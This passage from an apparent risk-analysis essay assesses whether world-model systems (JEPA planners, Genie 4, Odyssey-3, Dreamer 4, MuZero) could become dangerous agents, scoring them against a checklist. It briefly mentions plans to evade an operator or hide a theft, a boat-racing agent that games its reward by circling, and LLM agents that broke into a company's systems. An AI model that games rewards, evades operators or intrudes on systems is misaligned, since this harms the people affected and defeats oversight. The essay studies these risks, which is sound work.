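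They also tested whether the model had learned any physics, by measuring how much its prediction error rose after something odd happened. The error rose sharply when an object suddenly jumped to a new place, so the model had evidently learned that objects don't normally do this, at least in these small worlds. When an object changed colour, the increase was smaller and not statistically significant.

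LeWorldModel is weak early support for Byrnes's expectation that the successor to LLMs will need little computing power. It runs on little computing power itself, but it models only one simulated table, and we can't infer much from that about how much a model that covers offices, markets and computer networks would need.

### Distant goals

Basile Terver, LeCun and colleagues stated the central problem in the title of a 2026 paper, *What drives success in physical planning with joint-embedding predictive world models?* Distance to the goal is clearly one factor, because longer plans accumulate more error and require searching more sequences.

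Some short tasks are hard because the arm has to move away from the goal before it can reach it. To put a cup on the far side of a table, the gripper must first go to the cup, which may make the camera image look less like the goal picture. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) reports that V-JEPA 2-AC, given only the final picture, failed in all 50 pick-and-place trials with a cup and all 50 with a box.

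The paper's own system, HWM, adds a second predictor that takes longer steps, treating a series of arm movements as one compressed action. The planner first searches for a few of these compressed actions that lead to the goal picture. It then uses the first predicted embedding as a subgoal, so no person has to supply intermediate pictures, and searches for the individual movements that reach it.

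HWM succeeded in 70% of the cup trials and 60% of the box trials, and raised success at opening and closing drawers from 30% to 70%. A rival robot policy, π0.5-DROID, which takes instructions in words and learned largely by imitation, scored 68% with the cup and 36% with the box. HWM used about 77 times less training data, so this is a strong result for JEPA planning, although the two systems received their goals in different forms.

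In simulation, the researchers could vary the distance to the goal:

| Task | Distance to goal | One-level planner | Two-level planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 25 steps | 84% | 89% |
| Push-T | 50 steps | 55% | 78% |
| Push-T | 75 steps | 17% | 61% |
| New mazes | 5–8 cells | 100% | 100% |
| New mazes | 9–12 cells | 84% | 95% |
| New mazes | 13–16 cells | 44% | 83% |

The second level slows the decline but does not stop it. Prediction horizons are also still short. In the robot experiments, the researchers measured prediction accuracy only up to two seconds ahead. The ordinary predictor was more accurate up to about one second, and the upper-level predictor was more accurate from about 1.5 seconds. Two seconds is a long time for a gripper closing on a cup, but a plan to steal money or evade an operator would take hours or days.

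Zhang and colleagues extended the idea by giving each level its own latent space. Their hardest test was a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. A one-level planner reached the goal in 18% of trials, a two-level planner in 39% and a three-level planner in 73%. The upper levels kept the robot's position but lost the pose of its legs, which a route planner should ignore. At the lowest level, almost every place far from the goal looked equally far away, so distance could not guide the search. At higher levels, distance from the goal rose steadily along the corridors.

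This is progress on a problem that LeCun had called largely unsolved, but adding a fourth level reduced success in the maze to 63%. On Push-T, even a third level did badly, probably because the recordings were too short to train it. For real robots, the researchers only compared the planned movements with those of human operators in DROID, and they name a test on a physical robot as the next step.

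### Accurate predictions, bad plans

*The Sense Paradigm for World Models* (Hu, 2026) shows that better prediction would not fix all of these failures. The paper uses four tiny simulated worlds, each with an event that cannot be undone. A hard push may tip over a cup, a walker may step off a cliff, a box may get stuck against a wall, and a pole may fall. Hu trained world models on random behaviour in these worlds, using three standard defences against collapse: a slowly changing target network, a penalty on the variance and covariance of the embeddings, and LeWorldModel's SIGReg.

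When the goal was three steps away, LeWorldModel succeeded in at least 96% of trials in every world. At forty steps, the three methods failed in 38% to 52% of trials in the cup world and 41% to 76% in the cliff world. In most of these failures, the planner did something irreversible, either tipping over the cup or sending the walker off the cliff.

Hu then replaced the learned predictions with the true physics of each world. LeWorldModel still failed in 54% of the cup trials and 42% of the cliff trials. Prediction errors couldn't explain these failures, so they had to come from the cost function, which measured the distance between the predicted embedding and the goal. An upright cup and a tipped cup at the same spot look similar, and their embeddings were close together, so tipping the cup could count as progress toward the goal.

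Hu's remedy is a distance that depends on direction:

d(x → y) = Σ max(0, yᵢ − xᵢ).

Suppose an upright cup has the embedding (1, 0) and a tipped cup (0, 0). The distance from upright to tipped is 0, because neither number rises, but the distance back is 1. Training shortens the distance from a state to those that come later in the same recording and lengthens its distance to others. No tipped cup in the data stands up again, so the distance from tipped to upright becomes large without anyone labelling tipping as bad. With this method, which Hu calls Sense, the failure rate at the furthest goals fell to 0% for the cup, 1% for the cliff and 4% for the box, but was still 33% for the pole.

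These worlds are very small, with 32-by-32-pixel images, and Hu designed both the tests and the remedy. On LeWorldModel's own two-room task, the difference was modest (100% against 91%). Still, the experiment with perfect predictions is persuasive, and it complicates the missing-world-model objection. Hu's planner predicted the consequences of its actions perfectly but still walked off the cliff, because nothing in its objective distinguished a fall from a step forward.

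Searching for a plan can also be the bottleneck. *Mind the Gap* (2026) cites evidence that a planner with a limited number of samples can fail even when its world model is strong. Matoses Gimenez, Papuc and colleagues (2026), in *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models*, found the same in a simulated block-stacking task. They used LeWorldModel's training method, but each prediction covered a complete skill of 256 control steps, such as moving one block onto another. The planner solved over 90% of tasks that needed up to six skills, or about 1,500 control steps. On longer tasks, the search rather than the world model limited success.

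That result depended on hand-written labels for the skills and rules for when each was possible. The best version that learned its own codes succeeded only half to three quarters as often on tasks of two to five skills. Much of the advantage came from the rules about which actions were possible, which modestly supports Marcus's view that neural networks need explicit symbols alongside them.

The subtitle of *CriticJEPA* (2026), "World Models Are Better Critics Than Optimizers", suggests another division of labour. If that is right, JEPAs may first become useful for ranking actions proposed by another system, which could well be an imitator or an LLM.

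The doubts come from LeCun's own circle as well as from his rivals. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) describes the circle's late May preprints as showing that current models "stay brittle". LeCun also co-wrote the papers that report the sensitivity to camera position and the encoder that lost the robot arm.

### What AMI Labs has shown

In March 2026, AMI raised $1.03 billion for this line of research, far more than one would expect from the field's published results. JEPA is still a small field. *From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng et al., 2026) classifies only 5 of 163 papers presenting world models as JEPA work, though it probably understates the share because it concentrates on models that generate images or scenes.

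H-JEPA, a paper from October 2026, gives the clearest view of the research at Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI). All five authors list AMI as an affiliation, and they have released their code. The paper continues work that several of them did at Meta and at universities, and it uses LeWorldModel as the lowest level of its model. It therefore looks like steady progress rather than a sudden breakthrough, which fits LeCun's cautious five-year forecast.

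AMI says almost nothing about products. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026) summarises a TechCrunch report from September. It reports that Michael Rabbat, AMI's vice-president of world models, described the company as being in a "research and building phase" and would not discuss product plans. AMI has explored manufacturing, biomedicine and software for doctors through partnerships. Even Physicl, which supplies data to world-model developers, knows little about how they will use it. ClawBeat attributes the secrecy to a wish not to attract competitors.

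This silence justifies more uncertainty about AMI's progress, but it is not evidence of a hidden general agent. Like any well-funded laboratory, AMI may have better systems than it has published, so the papers set a lower limit on what it can do. But one would also expect secrecy from a company that has not yet decided what to sell.

### How much of an agent is there?

Measured against the seven conditions for a dangerous agent, the published JEPA systems have the basic machinery of planning but little of the scope:

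| Condition | Published JEPA systems, December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Predicts the results of actions | Yes, for particular robots and simulated worlds |
| Has an objective | Yes, but usually a single picture that a user supplies for one task |
| Turns predictions into choices | Yes, by searching for actions |
| Looks far ahead | No: seconds on real robots, longer in simple simulations |
| Covers a broad domain | No: the video encoder is broad, but the models of actions are narrow |
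| Learns in use | No: the world model stays fixed while it plans |
| Can act on important things | No: a robot arm on a bench, or a simulation |

New goals and more powerful machinery would be easy to add, but extending the planning horizon would be much harder. Going from two seconds to one day means multiplying the horizon by 43,200, or doubling it between 15 and 16 times. In the simulated maze, each new level of H-JEPA doubled the length of a step, and the benefit stopped after three levels. Larger steps would require fewer levels, but the model would have to predict more in each step. This arithmetic is crude, and one good idea could make it irrelevant, but it suggests how much has to change before a JEPA could plan a day's work.

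Breadth may be even harder to achieve. V-JEPA 2 could train on a million hours of video because people had already filmed and uploaded it. Learning what actions do also requires recordings of the actions, and V-JEPA 2's 62 hours of such data cover one type of robot arm. No comparable collection exists for everything a general agent might do in an office or a factory. Maes and colleagues suggest inferring the missing actions from video, which would help a great deal if it worked at scale.

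Another limit is that these planners are given their goals as images. A picture can show where a cup should be, but not that a company should stay solvent or that nobody should find out about a theft. Assran and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues propose connecting their world models to language so that users can state goals in words. Assran and colleagues have already joined V-JEPA 2's encoder to a language model, and the combined system answered questions about videos better than others of its size. If JEPA planners acquire broad goals in this way, they will be partly LLMs, and the risk will not have moved entirely from LLM research to JEPA research.

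## How close are generative simulators and the agents trained inside them?

Most work on world models uses diffusion or autoregressive generation, the methods behind most AI-made images and video, rather than JEPAs. Of the 163 papers that Wang and colleagues classify in *From Generation to Simulation*, 100 use these methods. In this larger field, "world model" covers two kinds of system. A generative simulator, such as Google DeepMind's Genie, produces what a person or an agent would see while moving around in a world. An agent such as Dreamer learns to act by practising inside a learned world that nobody else needs to see.

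As of December 2026, neither generative simulators nor the agents trained inside them are close to being general agents. The simulators can render almost any scene, but usually for no more than a few minutes, and they have no goals. The agent Dreamer 4 pursues goals, but only in the video game Minecraft. The gap between simulators and agents is narrowing, though, because companies have begun to build robot controllers directly on top of simulators.

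### How a video model responds to actions

An ordinary video generator turns a description into a finished clip. A simulator has to produce a frame, take in the user's next action and continue from there, because nobody knows in advance which keys the user will press.

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, give a full account of one such model, the simulator inside Dreamer 4. One network compresses each video frame into a list of numbers. A second network, the dynamics model, learns to recover these lists from noise. During training it receives a mixture

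x_τ = (1 − τ)x₀ + τx₁,

where x₁ is the compressed real frame, x₀ is random noise and τ runs from 0 (all noise) to 1 (no noise). It also receives the earlier frames and the player's actions, and it has to output x₁. When τ is near 0, the mixture contains almost nothing of the real frame, so the network can do well only by using the history and the latest action. If the player has just turned left, the trees should move to the right.

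The model generates each new frame by starting from pure noise and cleaning it up in four passes, while a typical diffusion model needs 64 or more. It then adds the frame to the history and takes the next action as input. One high-end graphics processor can generate 21 frames per second this way, slightly faster than Minecraft runs.

Hafner and colleagues limit the build-up of errors from frame to frame by having the network predict clean frames directly and by adding a little noise to the history, which makes the model less sensitive to its own mistakes. Dreamer 4's history is also limited to 9.6 seconds. If a player looks away from a wall for longer than that and then turns back, the model has to generate the wall again without the frames that showed it.

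A simulator also has to learn what each action does, and most video has no record of actions. The first Genie inferred the actions from unlabelled internet videos. Hafner and colleagues measured how many action labels a model needs. They trained on all 2,541 hours of their Minecraft video but supplied the actions for only part of it, then compared the results with a model given no actions and a model given all of them. On one standard measure of image similarity, 10 hours of actions closed 75% of the gap between those two models, and 100 hours closed all of it. On a second measure, the figures were 53% and 85%.

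They also withheld every action from two regions of the game, the Nether and the End, which look nothing like the ordinary landscape. The model had watched video of these regions, and it still closed 76% to 80% of the gap there. This is encouraging for building general world models, because the shortage of recorded actions is one of the main limits on JEPAs. But the result may not carry over to more varied kinds of action, since a Minecraft player's keys do much the same thing in every landscape, while a robot's joint movements and an office worker's decisions have much less in common.

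### Genie

Genie 3 takes a text description and generates a world that a user can move through. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) report that it runs at 24 frames per second in 720p resolution, stays consistent for a few minutes and can reproduce what a place looked like about a minute earlier. The consistency emerged from training the model to continue its own video, and the model stores no 3D map.

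Genie 3 accepted only camera movements and one generic "interact" button as actions, so Hafner and colleagues could not include it in their Minecraft comparison. Users could also type in a wide range of events, such as a change of weather or a new character, but an agent inside the world could not necessarily cause those events itself.

Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026) announced the successor in *Genie 4* on 27 October 2026. It adds sound, more natural human movement and better physics. Three weeks later DeepMind opened it to subscribers of its most expensive plan (Rivas and Kumar, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available*). Users can now rewrite the world in ordinary language while it is running. Google DeepMind's product page, *Genie 4*, no longer lists a narrow range of actions among the limitations. It still lists a duration of "a few minutes", the same phrase as fifteen months earlier, objects that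 drift or change, and trouble simulating several independent agents. Duration is probably the most important of these for an agent that has to carry out long plans, and it seems to have improved least.

The new model also depends heavily on LLMs. DeepMind's Gemini models interpret the user's prompts, plan sequences of events and help keep the world coherent. In an early robotics experiment, Gemini 4 Argon wrote a detailed plan for a task, and the system passed the steps to Genie 4 as captions while the simulation ran.

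This experiment is hard to interpret as evidence about planning. A simulator that responds to text may show a step succeeding because the caption describes success, whether or not a real robot could do it. One of DeepMind's example prompts has a laboratory robot that triggers tiny electric sparks as it dispenses liquid, which laboratory robots don't normally do. Following the prompt is useful for film-making, but testing a plan requires a simulator that shows the plan failing when it would fail in reality.

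### Marble, Atlas and the real-time model

World Labs has worked on both sides of a trade-off between video and solid geometry. Its Real-Time Frame Model generates interactive video, as Genie does. World Labs concedes that such models output only "what a viewer would see, not what is". It adds, in a passage that Transformer quotes, that a generated city may look flawless from above but falls apart when someone tries to drive through it.

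Marble, which the company released to the public in November 2025, avoids this by producing a 3D scene from text, images, video or a rough layout. World Labs' *Marble* (2025) lists the export formats as meshes, videos and Gaussian splats, which are clouds of soft coloured blobs. A building saved in a mesh stays in place indefinitely, even when it is out of view. But the scene is static until a game engine or physics program makes things move, so Marble on its own does not predict the results of actions in LeCun's sense.

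World Labs' next model, Atlas, handles text, images, video and 3D in one network. It can generate up to a minute of sharp video along a camera path the user chooses, and can rebuild a real place from a few photographs. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) lists robot simulation among its uses. The products World Labs offered after the November release are mostly for artists and game designers, such as tools for relighting a scene or converting it into a mesh.

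In September 2026, AMD, which makes chips for training AI, agreed to buy World Labs for $8.2 billion. *AMD acquires startup cofounded by 'godmother of AI' Fei-Fei Li* (Oreskovic, 2026) links the deal to AMD's rivalry with Nvidia. The price is good evidence of what the industry expects from World Labs' models, but it is very little evidence of whether they can support an agent.

### Odyssey and Cosmos

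Odyssey has moved fastest from simulation towards control. It described its first playable model as feeling like "a glitchy dream", though the model already produced a new frame every 40 milliseconds and could run for five minutes or more. The company presents Odyssey-3, which appeared in October 2026, as a general foundation on which customers can build controllers for many kinds of machine.

Popa (2026), in *Odyssey-3 world model controls robots, cars and drones from one base*, reports that Odyssey has shown its model completing tasks with robot arms after tens of hours of demonstrations, and recovering from mistakes that the demonstrations did not contain, such as a missed grasp. The model also guided drones indoors and played Grand Theft Auto V. A driving policy trained on about 20 hours of data drove a car on real roads in India. The robot company Flexion built controllers for its humanoids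 on the same model, and according to Odyssey these kept working under lighting changes in which the alternatives tested failed.

Twenty hours is very little data for learning to drive, which suggests that the model had already learned much of what it needed from video. Popa reports no rate of errors or human interventions, so it is unclear how well the car drives. A few successful drives can't show whether the system fails once in a hundred miles or once in a million.

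The larger version, Odyssey-3 Pro, scored 66.1 on Physics-IQ Verified, a test in which models continue videos of real experiments. Odyssey says this was the highest score reported on that leaderboard, but the score counts only the best of eight attempts at each task. Picking the best attempt requires already knowing the right answer, and a planner that relies on the model to find out what will happen doesn't know it. The score therefore overstates how useful the predictions would be for planning.

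The system is nonetheless cheap enough to sell. According to the Korean news report *오디세이, 영상으로 학습한 월드모델 하나로 로봇팔·휴머노이드·자동차까지 움직인다* (송, 2026), it has 14 billion parameters, a demonstration that involved turning on a lamp cost 20 cents, and more than ten robotics and vehicle companies are licensing it.

Nvidia's Cosmos 3 processes language, images, video, sound and actions in one architecture, and Nvidia presents it as a replacement for separate vision-language models, video generators and simulators. At the time of Nvidia's report, RoboArena, which ranks robot policies, rated a version with further training as the best policy model. Cosmos 3 can output actions directly, so V-JEPA 2-AC's win over the earlier Cosmos is weak evidence of how generative models compare with JEPAs now.

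### How far from a true simulator?

Engineers already have simulators with the laws of physics programmed in. *From Generation to Simulation*, by Wang and colleagues at China's Academy of Military Sciences, uses these as its standard. The researchers list eight things that a conventional simulator provides: a supply of objects and scenes, a physics engine, interaction, controllability, stability, feedback about the state of the world, diversity and measures of quality. They then classify 200 papers by which of these each mainly contributes to.

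Controllability is by far the most common topic, at 62.5% of the papers, followed by interaction and stability at 40% each. The physics engine is last, at 17%. Wang and colleagues call the popular topics relative strengths, but they also point out that these percentages measure research attention, which doesn't always match strength. Researchers may be writing so many papers about stability because generated worlds are still unstable.

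Their explanation of why these models go wrong is more useful. A physics engine calculates how a state evolves, while a generative model samples from what tended to come next in its training videos. The sample is usually plausible, but nothing forces the model to obey conservation laws or produce the same result twice. Objects appear or vanish without cause, collisions look wrong, and the same action can have different visible effects at different moments.

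The survey's most important finding for agents is that only 6 of the 163 systems let another program query an object's location or physical properties while the simulation is running. An ordinary game engine records whether a door is locked, but most generated worlds contain only a picture of the door. A developer who wants to reward an agent for unlocking it therefore needs a second model to judge from the picture whether the agent succeeded, and that judgement may be wrong.

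Without such records, a generative simulator mostly doesn't meet Marcus's definition of a world model, although it meets LeCun's fairly well. So, as with AMI's models, someone persuaded by Marcus has no special reason to expect the danger to move to Genie or Odyssey.

Oliver Cameron compares general-purpose world models with GPT-2. Odyssey's *The GPT-2 Moment for World Models Is Here* uses the comparison to invite developers to explore what world models can do, as they did with GPT-2. Transformer uses it to show how far world models still have to go. GPT-3 had over a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2 and far more data, and the data that world models need is scarcer than text. Startups are paying people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry with cameras strapped to their foreheads.

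Cameron seems to have made the comparison before Odyssey-3 came out, so it may already be a little out of date. GPT-2 appeared in 2019, about seven years before LLM agents hacked Hugging Face. World models could well develop faster with more money and help from AI, but the analogy gives a rough sense of the timescale.

### The Dreamer method

A simulator becomes part of an agent when something learns to act inside it. The Dreamer family does this by model-based reinforcement learning, which means learning to act from reward with the help of a learned world model. The idea goes back to 2018, when David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a small controller inside a learned latent environment. In its usual form, the method has six steps:

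1. Record some experience, including observations, actions and rewards.
2. Learn the dynamics. The model compresses each observation into a latent state and learns to predict the next state and the reward from the current state and the action.
3. Generate imagined trajectories. Starting from a recorded situation, the actor picks an action, the model predicts the next state and reward, and the cycle repeats. The real environment plays no part.
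4. Train the critic on these trajectories to estimate the total reward still to come from each state.
5. Train the actor to choose actions that lead to more reward than the critic estimated, and to avoid those that lead to less.
6. Let the improved actor loose in the real environment, add the results to the recordings and return to step 2.

The critic's training target in step 4 is

Rₜ = rₜ + γ[(1 − λ)vₜ + λRₜ₊₁],

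where rₜ is the predicted reward, vₜ is the critic's own estimate, and λ sets how far to rely on the imagined trajectory instead of that estimate. The estimate allows the actor to take account of rewards beyond the end of the trajectory. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less.

*From Generation to Simulation* reports that DreamerV3 learned more than 150 different environments without anyone adjusting its settings, and that DayDreamer used the method on a physical robot. The most famous test was getting a diamond in Minecraft, where a player has to gather wood, make tools, dig for stone and iron, make better tools and then find the diamond underground. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that every DreamerV3 agent trained on the game found diamonds within 100 million steps, starting from scratch and with no human examples.

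### Dreamer 4 and the diamond

Dreamer 4 attempts the diamond without step 6. Hafner and colleagues wanted an agent that could learn without acting in the real environment, because a half-trained policy controlling a physical robot may break it or hurt somebody. Their only data was the 2,541 hours of recorded play by paid contractors, including the players' mouse and keyboard actions and labels for events such as making a tool.

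They first trained the simulator on these recordings, then added small networks that predict the contractors' actions and the rewards for 20 tasks. Finally, the actor practised inside the simulator and the critic scored the results. The finished agent played 1,000 episodes of the real game, each lasting 60 minutes and starting in a new world with no equipment. Experienced humans need about 20 minutes, or some 24,000 actions, to get a diamond.

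Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of episodes, made an iron pickaxe in 29%, and found diamonds in 0.7%. OpenAI's VPT, an imitation-learning agent that used roughly a hundred times as much data, rarely got past making sticks. A policy that the researchers built on Gemma 3, one of Google's smaller open models for text and images, made an iron pickaxe in 11% of episodes.

The comparison with Gemma 3 partly supports LeCun. Even before any practice in the simulator, a policy that used Dreamer's representations did better than one that used Gemma's, although Gemma was trained with much more data and compute. Learning to predict video seems to teach something useful for action that Gemma lacked. But the comparison covers only one game, the video came from that same game, and Gemma 3 is much weaker than the strongest LLMs of 2026.

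Practice in the simulator also helped, especially with the hardest steps, probably because of the simulator's quality. People who tried 16 ordinary tasks inside it, such as building a wall or riding a boat, succeeded at 14, compared with 5 in Oasis, the best earlier simulator in the comparison. Oasis tended to complete a building by itself after the player had placed a few blocks, so an agent trained there would learn that placing a few blocks is enough to build a wall.

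Hafner and colleagues tried to prevent a similar optimism in their own model. They trained its predictions on ordinary stretches of play and left out the extra clips of successful players, so that it would not learn to expect success. Although one network both predicts and chooses actions, they arranged it so that the current task can influence the choice of action but not the prediction of what an action will do.

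The diamond result is limited evidence of long-range planning because, during the test, a fixed list of prompts led the agent through the intermediate tasks in order. People supplied the plan, much as they supplied V-JEPA 2-AC with pictures of each stage. The agent needed this help because its discount factor was 0.997 per step. At 20 steps per second, a reward one minute away counts for less than 3% of its value, and a diamond 20 minutes away would have almost no effect on the agent's current actions.

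The Dreamer 4 agent is also designed to stay close to human behaviour. It starts from a policy learned by imitating the contractors, rather than from the blank slate that some people fear in reinforcement learning, and its training penalises it for straying from that policy.

### Agents in generated worlds

An agent that could practise in Genie would have a far wider range of worlds than Minecraft offers. DeepMind has tried this with SIMA, its general agent for 3D virtual settings. Parker-Holder and Fruchter describe a test in which researchers generated several worlds with Genie 3 and gave SIMA a set of goals in each, which it pursued by sending navigation commands to the simulator. Genie 3 was not given the goals and simulated only the results of SIMA's commands.

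This tested whether the two systems could work together and did not show that SIMA had learned new skills there. DeepMind introduced SIMA 2, which is built on Gemini, in November 2025 and tried it in Genie 3's worlds too. A year later, the Genie 4 page still describes learning new skills in generated worlds as a future application. If it works, the world model will provide the environment for practice, but the part that understands instructions and pursues goals will be descended from an LLM, so it is hard to say that risk is moving away from LLMs.

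Driving shows what simulated practice can do with enough money and a narrow enough task. Transformer reports that Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million real miles and billions of virtual ones. It is unclear how many of the virtual miles came from learned simulators instead of conventional ones. According to the encyclopedia article *Genie (AI model)*, Waymo adopted Genie 3 as the basis for its own specialised world model in February 2026. Learned simulators are attractive because they can produce situations that are too rare or too dangerous to wait for on a real street.

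Waymo has a competent agent acting in the physical world, and learned simulation contributes to it. But the agent is far from general, because even with all its experience it can only drive. It also occasionally drives in circles for no obvious reason.

The evidence for robots is newer and more limited. Hafner and colleagues trained the Dreamer 4 simulator on robot video, and people could then steer a simulated arm to flip over a bowl or move a towel with believable results. The researchers did not train a robot policy in the simulator. Odyssey's robot arms and Flexion's humanoids carried out actions in the real world, but they started from human demonstrations as well as a world model, so it is difficult to say how much of their ability came from each.

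### Ineffable Intelligence and MuZero

David Silver led reinforcement learning at DeepMind from 2013 until 2026, then left to found Ineffable Intelligence. He raised over $1 billion for it in April 2026. According to Transformer, he is betting that superintelligence will come from systems that learn through experience and play, without imitating any human data. The company has no product and probably won't have one for a long time.

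Ineffable is a borderline case for the relocation claim because its approach doesn't require an explicit world model. An agent can learn by trial and error which actions lead to reward without predicting their effects. Silver's best-known system, AlphaZero, did look ahead, but it didn't need to learn a model of chess or Go because its programmers gave it the rules.

MuZero, the successor to AlphaZero, is not given the rules of the game. It instead uses three learned functions. The first turns recent observations into a hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and a possible move and predicts the next hidden state and the reward. The third takes a hidden state and estimates how well the game will turn out and which moves are promising. To choose a move, MuZero uses the second function to simulate many possible continuations and the third to evaluate them.

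Training adjusts all three functions together until the predicted rewards, outcomes and moves match what happened in play and what the search recommended. In a board game, the only reward is the final result. Yet MuZero planned well enough with these functions to match AlphaZero at Go and chess, and it also learned dozens of Atari video games.

So a system can learn a model good enough for planning from reward alone, without video prediction or human examples. DeepMind's engineers designed the second function to predict the next state, but what it learned came entirely from the game. Identifying world-model programs by their own descriptions is therefore risky. A company that describes its work purely as reinforcement learning could end up with a world model at least as useful to a planner as Genie, and much harder for an outsider to inspect because it produces no pictures.

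The reward is also a weak point in Silver's approach. Transformer describes an early OpenAI experiment in which agents learned to play a boat-racing game. They were supposed to finish the race, but found they could score more by going in circles and collecting points. An agent that learns only from reward has no human examples to suggest that its designers wanted something else.

### The systems against the checklist

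The seven conditions for a dangerous agent separate these systems quite sharply:

| Condition | Genie 4 | Odyssey-3 with trained policies | Dreamer 4 | MuZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts the results of actions | Partly, with unreliable physics | Yes, for several machines | Yes, in Minecraft | Yes, in one game at a time |
| Has an objective | No | Only the task of each policy | Yes, 20 tasks with rewards | Yes, winning or scoring |
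| Turns predictions into choices | No | Yes, through the policies | Yes, through a policy | Yes, by search |
| Looks far ahead | A few minutes, with drift | Not shown | Seconds, with a human plan for the rest | Many moves |
| Covers a broad domain | Yes, in what it can show | Fairly broad | No | No |
| Learns in use | No | Not shown | No | Only during training |
| Can act on important things | No | Yes, including a car | No | No |

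Marble scores lower than Genie 4 because its scenes don't respond to actions until somebody adds a physics program. Cosmos 3 resembles either Odyssey-3 or Genie, depending on its configuration. Waymo's driver would score well on everything except breadth and learning during use.

Odyssey-3 is the system to watch. Its predecessors were visually impressive toys, but within about a year the company had policies running on robot arms, humanoids, drones and a car. The company hasn't demonstrated a policy that keeps its own goal over hours or days, or one that chooses its own intermediate steps. Customers could add both abilities by connecting Odyssey-3 to an LLM that plans, roughly as DeepMind did with Gemini and Genie 4. That would be quicker than waiting for a video model to learn long-range planning.

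Learning in use is the condition that all of these systems meet least well. Silver has set out to achieve it, so Ineffable, if it succeeds, may supply the one capability that a company with an excellent simulator still lacks.

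## Do language-model agents already do what the objection says they cannot?

The relocation claim depends on the premise that LLMs lack a world model and will not acquire one. If that premise is true, an LLM agent in an unfamiliar environment should fail to work out what its actions do. It should get lost in long plans because it can't tell where the later steps lead. It should also give up or wander off when something blocks its way, because continuing to pursue its goal would require finding another route.

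As of December 2026, LLM agents can figure out how unfamiliar environments work, at least small ones on a screen. They also finish long tasks in software, and in July some of them broke into another company's systems. The objection is still plausible for physical skills and for learning from little experience, but it is no longer a good reason to rule out dangerous LLM agents.

An agent's successes are better evidence here than its failures. An agent might have a good world model and still fail because it plans badly or forgets what it has seen. Hu's planner, for example, walked off a cliff even with perfect predictions. An agent that succeeds must have got its knowledge of the environment from somewhere, and if the environment is new enough, it can't be copying what people did there.

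### What networks learn from lists of moves

The best-known evidence from inside a network comes from the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing discs and each move must trap and flip at least one opposing disc. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small GPT-type network on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network received each game only as a list of squares, such as C5 or F4, with no description of the board, and had to predict the next square.

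On new games, the network's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Li and colleagues then chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data, which cut a quarter of all possible games. The error rate was still 0.02%, so the network had not simply memorised games.

They next trained a probe, a second small network that predicts the contents of each square from the first network's internal activity. The best probe was wrong about 1.7% of the squares, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network. Finally, they altered the activity so that the probe classified a white disc as black, and the predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. The network was therefore using its representation of the board to predict moves. *Revisiting the Othello World Model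 Hypothesis* (2025) also concludes that language models trained on Othello learn the rules and structure of the game.

A system can also predict accurately with a poor world model. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) turned trips across Manhattan into lists of compass directions and trained networks to continue them. The network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route 97% of the time when given starting points and destinations it had not seen paired before.

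They tested its map by comparing routes that lead to the same intersection, with the driver heading for the same place. The same onward turns are possible after each route, so a network with a coherent map would treat them alike, but this one did so only about 10% of the time. When the researchers drew the map that the networks' directions implied, it had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers where Manhattan has none.

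They also tested what happens when a driver meets a detour. At each turn there was some chance that the researchers would replace the network's choice with a random legal one, after which the network had to find a new way to the destination:

| Chance of a detour at each turn | Valid routes, network trained on shortest routes | Valid routes, network trained on random wandering |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99% | 99% |
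| 1% | 69% | 99% |
| 10% | 8% | 100% |
| 50% | 0% | 97% |
| 75% | 0% | 74% |

As the objection predicts, the network in the middle column repeats what drivers do and goes wrong when a case is new. The network in the right-hand column has the same general design but learned from random walks through the city, and its map was much better, though still flawed. It was also larger and had far more data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of learning from random walks.

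Othello gave the same result. A network trained on championship games failed the coherence tests and its performance collapsed under detours, while one trained on random games did well on both. Experts avoid most of the situations beginners get into, so records of expert play contain little about how to get out of them. This suggests that narrow training data is more of an obstacle than sequence prediction itself. It may also help explain why LLMs improved once developers let them practise on tasks and make their own mistakes.

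Vafa and colleagues found similar gaps in full-sized LLMs. GPT-4 solved all their puzzles about seating three people. But when two sets of clues allowed the same arrangements, its answers about which further clues were possible usually differed between the two sets. These results are two years old, so we can infer little from them about the models of late 2026, but they show that good performance on familiar tasks is weak evidence of a world model.

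### A theorem about general agents

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, worked out what an agent must have learned if it is good at reaching many different goals. They assume a simple kind of environment:

- It has a finite number of states and at least two actions.
- The chance that an action leads from one state to another never changes.
- The agent can see the whole state.
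- The agent can eventually get from any state to any other.

A goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, such as cleaning the kitchen, then cleaning the living room, then returning to the charger. It can also be a choice between several such sequences. The agent chooses its actions without randomness. It counts as competent if, for every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best chance any agent could have.

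Now let p be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Richens and colleagues proved that anyone who can set the agent goals and watch its choices can calculate an estimate p̂ with an error of at most

|p̂ − p| ≤ √[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

In the proof, the agent chooses between two bets. Suppose the gripper on its rail sometimes slips, so the command to move right succeeds with unknown probability p. The researcher tells the agent to try the move 100 times from the same cell, returning there after each try. The agent may aim for a "low" goal, which it reaches if at most r tries succeed, or a "high" goal, which it reaches if more than r do. Its first action commits it to one of the two goals.

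If p is 0.8, a good agent picks the high goal when r is 50 and the low goal when r is 95. The researcher raises r one step at a time, sees the agent switch at r = 80, and estimates p as 80/100. By repeating this for every state, action and outcome, the researcher builds a complete world model without looking inside the agent.

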